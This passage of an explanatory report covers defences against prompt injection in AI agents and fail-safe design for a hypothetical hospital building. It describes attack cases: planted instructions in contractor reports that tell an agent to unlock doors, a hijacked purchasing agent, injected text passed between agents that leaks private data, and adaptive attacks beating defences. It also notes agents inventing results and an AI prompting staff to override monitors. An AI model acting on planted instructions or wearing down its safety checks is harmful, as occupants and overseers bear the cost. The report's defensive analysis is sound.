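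*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers stopped that attack by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the visitor's text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from information, so the paper argues that something outside the model has to enforce the difference.

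Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps, but attackers can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. A valid credential doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check on whose behalf an agent is acting, because a credential does not establish which actions the agent may take.

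### Advice from six security agencies

Six cyber security agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote joint guidance on these risks, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), gives a hypothetical example of a confused deputy. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

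The agencies recommend using credentials that expire when a job ends and checking permissions again for each request. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions, and people should decide in advance which actions need human approval.

Permissions do not remove the risks that come from connections between agents and tools, which the agencies call structural risks. In their example, a small flaw makes several agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system overloads. Some agents then produce made-up results, which others treat as true. The agencies recommend looking for such problems with STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson describes in her handbook.

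They advise organisations that are starting out to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. Under this advice, the hospital could let an agent adjust the temperature in the lobby, but probably not in the battery room. The guidance mainly addresses office IT. It relies on expert judgement and invented scenarios, so it doesn't show how much each precaution reduces risk.

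### Progent: rules outside the model

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules. The rules cover the type of action and its details, so they can allow temperature changes in some wards but not others. The software blocks any action that no rule allows.

Rules broad enough for every task would let many attacks through. Progent therefore uses a language model to write rules for each task and revise them along the way. Suppose an engineer asks the hospital's agent to read a contractor's report and save cooling in empty wards:

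1. The rule-writing model lets the agent read the report and the occupancy data, and set ward temperatures between 20°C and 24°C.
2. The agent finds that only ward 5 is empty, so the rule-writing model restricts temperature changes to ward 5. This change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
3. The report contains a planted instruction to unlock the basement. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it and the software refuses.
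4. If the planted text also fools the rule-writing model into adding a permission for doors, a separate logic program detects that the new rules allow more than the old ones. The change then needs approval.

The hospital could have a person approve such changes, or have software accept or refuse them all.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests assumed a careless user who approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the rule updates needed approval.

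Later tests were less favourable. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools on this approach, ran Progent with a small model on part of AgentDojo. Progent still cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool the rule-writing model did no better. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

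Progent also does worse on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this and involve more tools. Progent completed far fewer of these because it had difficulty identifying which tools each task needed.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested an adapted version of Progent on agents that type commands directly into a computer's operating system. The adapted version gave no clear security benefit, and it cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. A likely reason is that a single command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that separates good commands from bad ones.

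This suggests giving the hospital's agent a few narrow tools, such as "set ward temperature". Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent can't yet control an agent that clicks through screens, so it would not constrain one that uses the receptionist's account to change the door schedules.

### CaMeL: plans that outside text can't change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose an engineer asks the hospital's agent to read a contractor's report and create a work order for any fault it mentions:

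1. A planning model sees the engineer's request but not the report. It writes a short program that fetches the report, extracts the fault and creates the work order.
2. A second model reads the report and returns "loose fan". This model can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each action.

A planted instruction to unlock the basement can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees it. At worst, it ends up in the work order. But outside text can still affect which of the planned steps the software carries out. For example, a contractor who invents a fault will get a work order for it. CaMeL also can't stop a technician from reading the planted instruction in the work order and following it.

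CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It blocked every attack of the kind it was meant to stop, but processed nearly three times as much text. Its planning model has to write the program before it reads anything, and it can't do that if the engineer asks the agent to follow whatever the equipment manual recommends. For this reason, CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks.

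Using several agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The coordinating agent passed the text to a third agent as part of a request. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with software that keeps outside text out of the instruction channel.

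The researchers tested both arrangements with five models. Averaged across the models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the separate channels. The benefit was greatest for older models. Without defenses, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, although the researchers caution that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

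The table compares the main results. The last two rows take their figures for completed tasks from a separate benchmark without attacks.

| Defence | Tested or reported by | Successful attacks, without and with defence | Tasks completed, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, small model | Narisetty and colleagues | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45%, 27% |
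| CaMeL, one agent | Narisetty and colleagues | None with defence | 84%, 77% |
| CaMeL in each of several agents | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9%, 0.2% | 22 percentage points fewer |
| The same with separate channels | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9%, 0.0% | 25 percentage points fewer |

The two strongest models lost fewer points, about 14 with separate channels. Small models do worse. They completed only 25.6% of ordinary tasks with a related defence that *CapLite* (2026) describes for them. Removing the check outside the model raised that figure by 5.6 points, but then 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

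These defences stop most of the attacks in the benchmarks, but attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve earlier defences, which relied on models to recognise or resist planted text, also looked strong until researchers designed attacks against them. Most of those defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Rules in ordinary software are probably harder to defeat, but few people have tried as hard to defeat them.

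### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline that needs no special software. Until models can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes text that an outsider could have written.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
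- **C:** it can change things or send messages outside.

An attacker usually needs all three, the first to reach the agent, the second to get at something valuable, and the third to do harm with it. The hospital's original agent has all three, because it reads contractors' emails, has access to building systems, and can change set points and door schedules.

The hospital could split the agent in two. One agent would read emails but have no access to the building's systems. The other would control temperatures but read only sensor data. However, if the first agent passed free text to the second, that text could contain a planted instruction, as in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment. The first agent should therefore fill in a form with fixed choices, such as "fan", "ward 5" and "loose".

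Meta illustrated the rule with hypothetical agents instead of test results, and warned that a person might approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, such as confusing the battery room with the boiler room, which can happen even if the agent never reads an email.

### A permission table for the hospital

Suppose the hospital limits its agent to saving energy in wards and offices:

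| Data or equipment | The agent may read | The agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Number of people in each zone, without names | Nothing |
| Ward and office temperatures | All | Set points between 20°C and 24°C, by at most 1°C an hour |
| Ward and office fans | Speed and faults | Speed within set limits, but no smoke-control settings |
| Battery room | Temperature | Nothing |
| Power | Electricity use | Nothing |
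| Fire panel | Alarm status, through a one-way gateway | Nothing |
| Doors | Nothing | Nothing |
| Emails and contractors' reports | Nothing | Nothing |
| Its own permissions and logs | Nothing | Nothing |

A gateway between the agent and the building management system should enforce the table and refuse anything not on it. Putting the table in the agent's instructions would not be enough, because the instructions are only text for the model to interpret. Limits built into the equipment would be even harder to bypass.

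If the agent requests 30°C in ward 5, the gateway rejects the request. It also rejects any command to the doors, whatever led the agent to send it. The agent also meets Meta's rule because it reads no text from outsiders.

The hospital gives up some useful functions in return. The agent can no longer read a contractor's note about a loose fan and connect it with a warm battery. It can still detect that the battery is warming, but a person has to find out why.

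### Permitted actions can combine into a forbidden effect

The gateway checks one command at a time, so it can miss harm that several commands cause together. Suppose the hospital has 24 zones that share a chilled-water plant with the battery room. On a hot afternoon, the plant can supply 500 kilowatts of cooling. The battery room needs 40 kilowatts, and each zone needs 15 at a set point of 24°C or 22 at 20°C.

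With every zone at 24°C, the total is 400 kilowatts (24 × 15 + 40). If the agent lowers every zone to 20°C over four hours, the total rises to 568 (24 × 22 + 40). The plant is then 68 kilowatts short, and the batteries may overheat. The agent has no permission to change the battery room's cooling, but it has reduced that cooling with commands that were all within their limits.

The hospital could add a rule that caps the zones' total cooling at 460 kilowatts, which would let the agent cool 14 zones to 20°C but not 15. But someone has to think of this rule first. Ten permitted actions can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, not counting differences in order, size or timing.

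Combinations can also leak information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that is allowed to send email, where a planted instruction can cause it to send sensitive data in a message that looks ordinary. If the hospital let its agent email contractors about repairs, the agent could tell an outsider which corridors were empty. CaMeL can reduce this risk by checking where the data in a message came from.

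An attacker who uses only permitted actions is also the hardest to test against. Narisetty and colleagues did not test Progent against such an attack, but say they plan to do so in their next study.

### Air does not follow software permissions

Under the permissions in the table, the agent can't change anything on the fire panel, but it can still make a fire worse. If a bin smoulders in one ward and the agent has just turned up the fans, they may carry smoke to other wards before a detector responds. The fire alarm overrides the fans only once it sounds, which limits the spread from then on.

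The agent can affect doors through air pressure too. If the fans push more air into a corridor than they remove, the pressure difference across a door might reach 50 pascals. On a two-square-metre door, that is a force of 100 newtons. Opening the door against this pressure takes about half that force at the handle, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, on top of the door's normal resistance. A frail patient might not manage it, even though every lock is open and the agent has never sent the door a command.

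The hospital's engineers therefore need to list how each permission can affect the building as well as the software. For the fans, the list would include smoke, door forces and the temperature of any room that shares the ducts. They could then limit the difference between supply and exhaust air, in addition to the speed of each fan.

### How permissions grow

Even a careful table may become too permissive over time, because staff tend to notice a missing permission when it blocks their work but not one the agent no longer needs. A facilities engineer might give the agent access to door schedules for a weekend repair and forget to remove it. The six agencies call this buildup of permissions scope creep and warn that it can spread when agents trust each other.

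Each new permission can add more risk than it appears to. Suppose the agent starts with two sources of information and two systems it can control. A misleading entry in either source could affect either system, so there are four possible routes to harm. A year later, the agent has five sources and controls four systems, including the doors, which makes 20 routes. Adding contractors' emails as a sixth source would create four more, one of them from the emails to the doors.

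In March 2026, less than five months after Meta published its Rule of Two, an incident at the company showed how much harm a seemingly modest permission can do. According to the anonymous tutorial site hackernoobtips (2026), an internal AI agent could post on a company forum without a person's approval. It posted bad advice, which set off a chain of events that exposed sensitive company and user data for about two hours to employees not authorized to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The site is a weak source for the details, and the case does not show permissions growing over time. But requiring approval for each post would have given someone a chance to catch the bad advice.

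The hospital could make every permission expire after 90 days unless the head of the affected domain renews it. The agent would then keep its access to the doors only if the head of security renewed it, even if the facilities engineer had requested that access. This would restore some of the organisational separation that a shared agent removes, provided that the head of security reads each request before approving it.

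## Can fixed limits outside the AI protect what matters most?

Permissions limit which commands an AI agent can send, but permitted commands can still overheat the example hospital's battery room. A fixed limit guards against the overheating itself. The AI runs the cooling until the room approaches a dangerous temperature, and then a simpler system that the AI can't alter takes over. Such a limit can stop most harm that a sensor can detect and a simple machine can prevent. It fails if engineers set it wrongly, if the simpler system depends on something the AI controls, or if staff switch that system off.

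### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains its three parts. A high-performance controller does the everyday work but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A simple, safe controller handles dangerous situations. A monitor switches between them using a rule that engineers have to design for each use.

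*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slow program is correct, but can't prove it for the fast one. The fast program can rearrange the items but can't add, delete or change any, and a simple test checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct, however faulty the fast program is.

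Commands to physical equipment are harder to check because the best command may be unknown, for example how much cooling is ideal for the next hour. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks where a command would lead and lets it through if the safe controller could still recover afterwards.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight control software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control rules from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

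According to Sha, engineers must prove that the complex part of such a system can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part acts in time and still works when the expected faults occur. In the hospital, the AI must therefore be unable to reprogram the safe controller, change its limit or cut its power.

Having one simple part matters more than having two different designs. Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, that splitting a budget between diverse versions can make a system either more or less reliable, whereas a simple, reliable core protects the critical functions. This is another reason to back up the hospital's AI with a thermostat instead of a second AI.

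### When the monitor has to step in

Simplex is one of a family of methods called run-time assurance, which check a controller's commands while the system is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) stresses that a system can be within its limits and already unsafe. A car two feet from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but at 100 miles an hour it can't stop in time. If the car is at distance d from the wall and can brake at a rate a, its highest safe speed is √(2ad).

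The same reasoning gives a switching temperature for the battery room. Suppose the room must stay at or below 32°C and can warm by at most 0.5°C a minute. The monitor takes a reading every minute, and full cooling needs five minutes to take effect. The room could then warm for six minutes after a reading, so the monitor must step in at:

32 − 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 29°C

If the hospital let its AI control this room's cooling, a hot afternoon might go as follows:

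1. The AI reduces the cooling to save energy, and the room warms from 26°C.
2. The monitor reads its own thermometer and does nothing below 29°C.
3. At 29°C, the monitor cuts off the AI's commands, and a thermostat opens the chilled-water valve fully.
4. The room may warm to 32°C while the cold water arrives, and then it cools.
5. The thermostat stays in charge until the room has been below 26°C for half an hour.

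Hobbs and colleagues call the rule in the last step "latched". An unlatched monitor would give control back to the AI as soon as the room was safe again, and control might then keep switching between the AI and the thermostat.

A monitor can also adjust a command without taking over from the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this shielding. If the AI set cooling to 10% and the room needed at least 30%, the shield would raise it to 30%. Google DeepMind's AI for cooling data centres also worked within limits set outside the AI.

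Run-time assurance has saved at least one life. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dived more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to check only where the aircraft was heading, even though the untrusted controller was a person.

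Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety check does not get harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they replace that controller. The hospital could switch to a new AI model without having its thermostat approved again.

The AI still has to be reasonably reliable, because the thermostat can fail too. Suppose the thermostat fails one in every 100 times it has to take over. If the AI's mistakes require it to take over once every ten years, the room overheats about once in 1,000 years. If they require it to take over every day, the room overheats more than three times a year.

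### Decisions that a simple limit can't check

A thermostat can enforce a maximum temperature, but no simple device can tell whether an email about an urgent repair is genuine. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws this distinction for AI agents that change cloud computing systems. Ordinary shields enforce exact limits on a system's state, but a check on whether a change makes sense can give only a probable answer.

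Zheng and colleagues recommend separating an AI's capability from its authority. The AI may propose anything, but its proposals affect equipment only while conditions outside the AI hold. *ADMITBench* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to test language models for industrial use. The model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator either accepts it or reports the first check that failed. The benchmark measures how good the proposals are and is not a certified protection system.

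The hospital can therefore use fixed limits for battery temperature, fan pressure and the release of exit doors in a fire. It still needs permissions and a person for decisions such as letting in a contractor at night.

### Keeping fire suppression outside the AI

Suppose the AI runs the battery room's cut-off and alarm, while the gas suppression has its own smoke detector, controller and power supply. If c is the chance that a fault in the AI disables both of its layers when a battery overheats, the number of fires a year is:

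0.1 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.1 × 0.1) × 0.01

With c at 1%, the result is about 0.00002, twice the original frequency. Keeping the suppression outside also helps if the AI is much better or worse than that:

| Chance that the AI disables every layer it runs | Fires if the AI runs all three layers | Fires if suppression stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 times the original | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 101 times | 2 times |
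| 10% | 1,001 times | 11 times |
| 100% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Even in the last row, the hospital would have one fire in 1,000 years. Moving the cut-off outside the AI as well would reduce the rate to one in 10,000 years, because the AI could then disable only the alarm.

These figures hold only if the AI doesn't make batteries overheat more often. If its cooling decisions caused a battery to overheat once a year instead of once every ten years, every frequency in the table would be ten times as high. The hospital therefore needs the temperature limit as well as the independent suppression.

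### How aircraft share computers safely

Integrated modular avionics is the strongest precedent for combining control systems safely. Older airliners had a separate computer for almost every function. Integrated modular avionics runs many functions on shared computers, which saves weight, wiring and spare parts. Boeing reportedly took about 2,000 pounds off the 787 this way.

The ARINC 653 standard sets out how such a computer keeps its programs apart. Each program runs in a partition, which has its own area of memory and fixed slots of processor time. If the hospital's four domains shared a computer like this, each might get 25 of every 100 milliseconds. If the cooling program got stuck in a loop, the operating system would interrupt it at the end of its slot and start the door program on time. The hardware would stop the cooling program from overwriting the door program's memory, and the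 two could exchange only the messages that engineers had configured.

DO-297, published in 2005, gives guidance on developing and approving these systems. The supplier of the shared computer must show that the partitions hold, the developer of each program must show that it works within its partition, and the company that combines them must show that the whole system is safe. Partitions can't help if the computer itself fails, so engineers run important functions on more than one computer. The Boeing 777 and Airbus A380 also keep their main flight control computers separate from the shared ones, just as the hospital would keep its fire suppression separate.

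A language model that serves four domains in one context could support few of these proofs:

| What engineers must show | In a partitioned aircraft computer | In one language model's context |
|---|---|---|
| One function can't corrupt another's data | Hardware protects each partition's memory | No, because anything the model reads can affect anything it writes |
| One function can't delay another | Each has fixed time slots | Partly, because outside software can stop a slow answer but can't guarantee a useful one |
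| Functions exchange only approved data | Engineers configure the channels | Partly, because outside software can restrict the model's tools but not what mixes in its context |
| Engineers can change one function without disturbing others | They test the changed partition and its connections | No, because a new version of the model affects all four |

The hospital could run four sessions of the model, each with its own context and tools. Ordinary software could then keep their data apart, although the sessions would still share the model's weaknesses. But the agent could no longer combine information from different domains unless somebody built a channel for it. Sharing context makes the agent useful across domains, but it also prevents engineers from proving that the domains are separate.

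### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC applies to building systems as well as industrial plants. It favours designs in which the OT network sends data to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the network. The hospital could send the AI a copy of its battery temperatures, for example through a data diode.

The agencies also advise owners to limit how much equipment an AI controls without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens. They should ask vendors for a way to turn AI features off.

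The guidance is firmest that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible data and may not be reliable enough. The hospital's AI could warn the night technician about a hot battery, but it should not decide whether to dismiss an alarm or hold back the suppression gas.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no failure rates. Models have improved since December 2025, which weakens the argument based on reliability, but showing that one is dependable enough would still take a very large number of tests.

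### Standards for AI in safety systems

The main international standards on this subject were unfinished in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it gives advice rather than requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. According to ISO/IEC, a more detailed specification, TS 22440, was still in draft in April 2026, when comments closed on its volume of examples.

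TS 22440 matters because the draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on it for some AI software. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 builds on it. The current edition dates from 2010, and IEC lists a clarification on AI among the main changes in the next one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft on the website of BSI, Britain's standards body, divides AI software into classes. It covers class I, which engineers can develop and check with existing methods, but it covers class II, which needs extra methods, only in combination with TS 22440. A language model that makes open-ended decisions would probably belong to a third class, for which no known methods are good enough.

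Other industries are at a similar stage. *GURU* (2026) notes that aviation regulators have issued guidance on AI components that learn from data, but the industry's joint process standard is still in development. It also notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects nuclear plants to use physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

The hospital doesn't need to wait for these standards if its safety systems stay conventional. Engineers can already certify a temperature cut-off that contains no AI. They would have to treat the AI as a possible cause of overheating. Under IEC 61511's rule for routine control, they also could not assume that the system the AI runs fails less than one time in ten.

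### Wrong limits and shared resources

A monitor can work as designed and still enforce the wrong limit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the engineers' model of it. Suppose the hospital installs new batteries that can warm the room by 0.8°C a minute instead of 0.5°C. The monitor still switches at 29°C, but the room can now reach 33.8°C before the cooling takes effect.

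An AI may also help to write the limits. Zheng and colleagues point out that a logically valid rule can leave out an important exception. "Run the fans at full speed above 29°C" would be dangerous in the battery room if it still applied after the fire system had released its gas.

The safe controller also needs resources that the AI can't use up. If the agent overcooled the wards and used too much of the plant's chilled water, the thermostat would open the battery room's valve fully, but too little cold water would arrive. The hospital could prevent this by reserving 40 kilowatts of cooling for the batteries or giving the room its own cooling unit.

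Some systems have no obvious safe state. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a ground vehicle can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying and may circle instead. A hospital in a power cut is more like the aeroplane, because disconnecting a hot battery prevents a fire but may cut power to an operation. The electrical engineer and the fire safety officer therefore have to agree in advance which battery to disconnect first and how much reserve power the operating theatres must keep.

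### Monitors that share the AI's sensors

If an AI and a monitor rely on the same thermometer and it sticks at 25°C, neither will respond when the room overheats. Suppose the monitor misses one overheating in 1,000 because of its own faults, and the shared thermometer is stuck during 10 in 1,000. The monitor then misses about 11 in 1,000. General Design Criterion 24 guards against this problem in nuclear plants.

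A monitor can also repeat the AI's mistakes about what a sensor measures. Zheng and colleagues describe how later checks can be formally correct but based on a wrong picture of the world. If the AI labelled the battery room's thermometer as the boiler room's, a monitor using the AI's list of sensors would apply the boiler room's limit to the battery room.

The hospital should give the monitor its own thermometer, wired directly to it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that different types of sensor are less likely to fail together, so it would help if this thermometer worked differently from the AI's. One could measure the air and the other the battery casings, so that cold air from a vent wouldn't distort both readings.

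### Staff who override the limit

People sometimes need to override a safety system. A technician may have to lock off the suppression gas before working in the battery room, because some gases can suffocate people. But if the technician forgets to unlock it, the room has no suppression. If staff left the gas locked off 5% of the time, the suppression system's chance of failing when needed would rise from 1% to about 6%. A key switch left in the wrong position also helped the Triton intruders.

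False alarms make overrides more likely. A battery overheats once in ten years, so a monitor that interrupts the AI by mistake once a month would raise about 120 false alarms for every real emergency. Staff might reasonably conclude that the monitor was broken. An AI could also encourage overrides, without intending to deceive, by reporting how much energy the monitor wastes.

The hospital can make an override visible and temporary. The suppression lock could sound a buzzer at the fire panel until somebody releases it, and the monitor could switch itself back on after an hour. A technician should have to turn a physical key to override either system, so that neither the AI nor someone with a stolen password can do it.

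### Running the building by hand

Manual control is a fallback only if enough people can still do it. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by SANS, a security training company. Only 15% said their sites could fully sustain safe manual operation of critical processes for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said their sites could partially do so, and 40% did not know.

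Security executives in a separate SANS survey were more optimistic. They all expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's office systems, and 62% expected it to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026) cautions in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS did not disclose how many executives took part. Seven security vendors sponsored the research.

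The survey's respondents worked across industry, not just in hospitals, and its results do not show that AI has caused a loss of skill. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had practised a written plan for reduced or manual operation, but it had asked a different question, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether manual skill has declined.

The answers do show how fragile this fallback can be. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Only 29% tested their recovery plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. According to Zorz, plant managers and frontline staff had to attend only 58% of the exercises, although they would run the plant by hand.

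CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest keeping operators in practice by teaching them to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate thermometer or their own senses.

A conventional controller should therefore take over first, because its ability to run a chiller doesn't fade without practice. People would still have to handle whatever it couldn't. Running the hospital's four domains by hand for 48 hours would take 16 twelve-hour shifts, or eight trained people working two each. The hospital could check whether it has those eight people by switching off the agent for a weekend in mild weather, with the conventional controllers ready to take over if something went wrong.

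## When do the gains justify joining control systems?

Independent thermostats, separate fire panels and practice running equipment by hand all cost money, so the example hospital needs to know how much its AI would save. The best evidence of savings comes from AI that controls only cooling. The hospital can get those savings without letting the same AI unlock doors or hold back fire suppression.

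### Cooling at Google's data centres

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began with an AI that only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the AI learned from past sensor readings which settings used the least energy. The AI also predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to avoid recommending settings that would break operating limits.

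In tests at a working data centre, the AI's recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The published graph covers one typical test day, when efficiency improved after staff turned the recommendations on and worsened after they turned them off. This shows that the AI improved efficiency, but not how much energy it would save over a year.

Operators found that carrying out the advice took too much work, so by 2018 the AI controlled the cooling directly. It saved about 30% on average in its first months, according to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The AI chose new settings every five minutes, with several safeguards:

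- It discarded any action whose effects it could not predict confidently.
- It checked the remaining actions against a list of safety limits that the operators had written.
- The data centre's own control system checked the commands again, against a separate set of limits.
- Operators could return to conventional control at any time.

DeepMind also accepted smaller savings by restricting the AI to a narrow operating range. The hospital would make the same trade if it wrote safety margins into its agent's limits.

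### Trials in commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane to test a similar AI at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account than the earlier announcements. In reinforcement learning, software improves by observing the results of its own actions.

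Each trial lasted three months. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the chillers on alternate days, so both faced similar weather. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Under the AI, cooling used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the AI might save more in a building whose controller is less well tuned.

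The AI had to obey 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the conditions that those commands produced, such as temperatures. The building management system could also change an unsafe command before it reached the equipment. The limits were difficult to write because facility managers struggled to list every rule in advance, though they could easily tell whether a particular situation broke one. The hospital would face the same problem with its permission table.

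The AI saved a smaller percentage in hot weather and at high demand, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves fewer choices. If the hospital switched its AI off on the hottest days, when the battery room most needs cooling, it could still use it on the days when the AI was most effective.

These were good tests, but there were only two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as field experiments rather than evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

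### Field results from 2025 and 2026

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods of controlling a heat pump in an occupied house, for a month each. Model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the building, cut the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%). Reinforcement learning cut it by 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%), but it kept the house cooler and the occupants reported discomfort three times. The intervals are too wide to show which method saves more.

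A much longer trial ran from 2020 to 2025 in a large office building. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* reports that model predictive control cut energy use there by 45% when the researchers set it to maximise efficiency.

Language models have less evidence behind them. One of the studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed applied a language model to a hospital's chillers and reported a 1.9% gain over an expert's policy, but this was research rather than a working deployment.

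The savings depend partly on what the researchers compared the AI with:

| Test | Compared with | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| House, reinforcement learning (Mulayim and colleagues) | A constant temperature setting | 20.9% |
| House, predictive control (Mulayim and colleagues) | A constant temperature setting | 18.1% |
| Mixed-use building (Luo and colleagues) | A tuned conventional controller | 13% |
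| University campus (Luo and colleagues) | A tuned conventional controller | 9% |
| Hospital chillers (reviewed by Neubauer and colleagues) | An expert's policy | 1.9% |

The buildings differ in other ways too, but a hospital with well-tuned chillers should probably expect less than one that has neglected them.

Some published savings are also too high because the researchers measured only part of a building (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026, *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*). If an AI lets one room get colder in winter, heat flows in from the rooms around it, so those rooms need more heating. In a simulated building where the AI controlled a quarter of the floor area, heating that part cost 18% less, but heating the rest cost 4% more. The saving was about 1.5% of the whole bill.

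When prices are steady, the error as a multiple of the true saving is the rate at which heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, divided by the rate at which it passes between the room and the outdoors. In the simulated building, the inner walls let through twice as much heat as the outer ones, so the measured saving was about three times the true one. If a room has no outside walls, none of the measured saving is real. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this error.

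Many systems have not yet produced savings. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a learning controller for hotels that makes recommendations for 104 cooling units but doesn't act on them. Their paper, *From Data to Valves*, says real savings are "not yet established". Fixed software limits how far a valve can move in each five-minute step, and the AI can't change that limit.

Ali and colleagues also calculate savings separately from the controller, by comparing metered energy use with a model's estimate of what the building would have used without the AI. The hospital should do something similar. In a study by He and Jazizadeh, a language-model agent was only 49% accurate on questions about energy costs, so an agent like that should not report its own savings.

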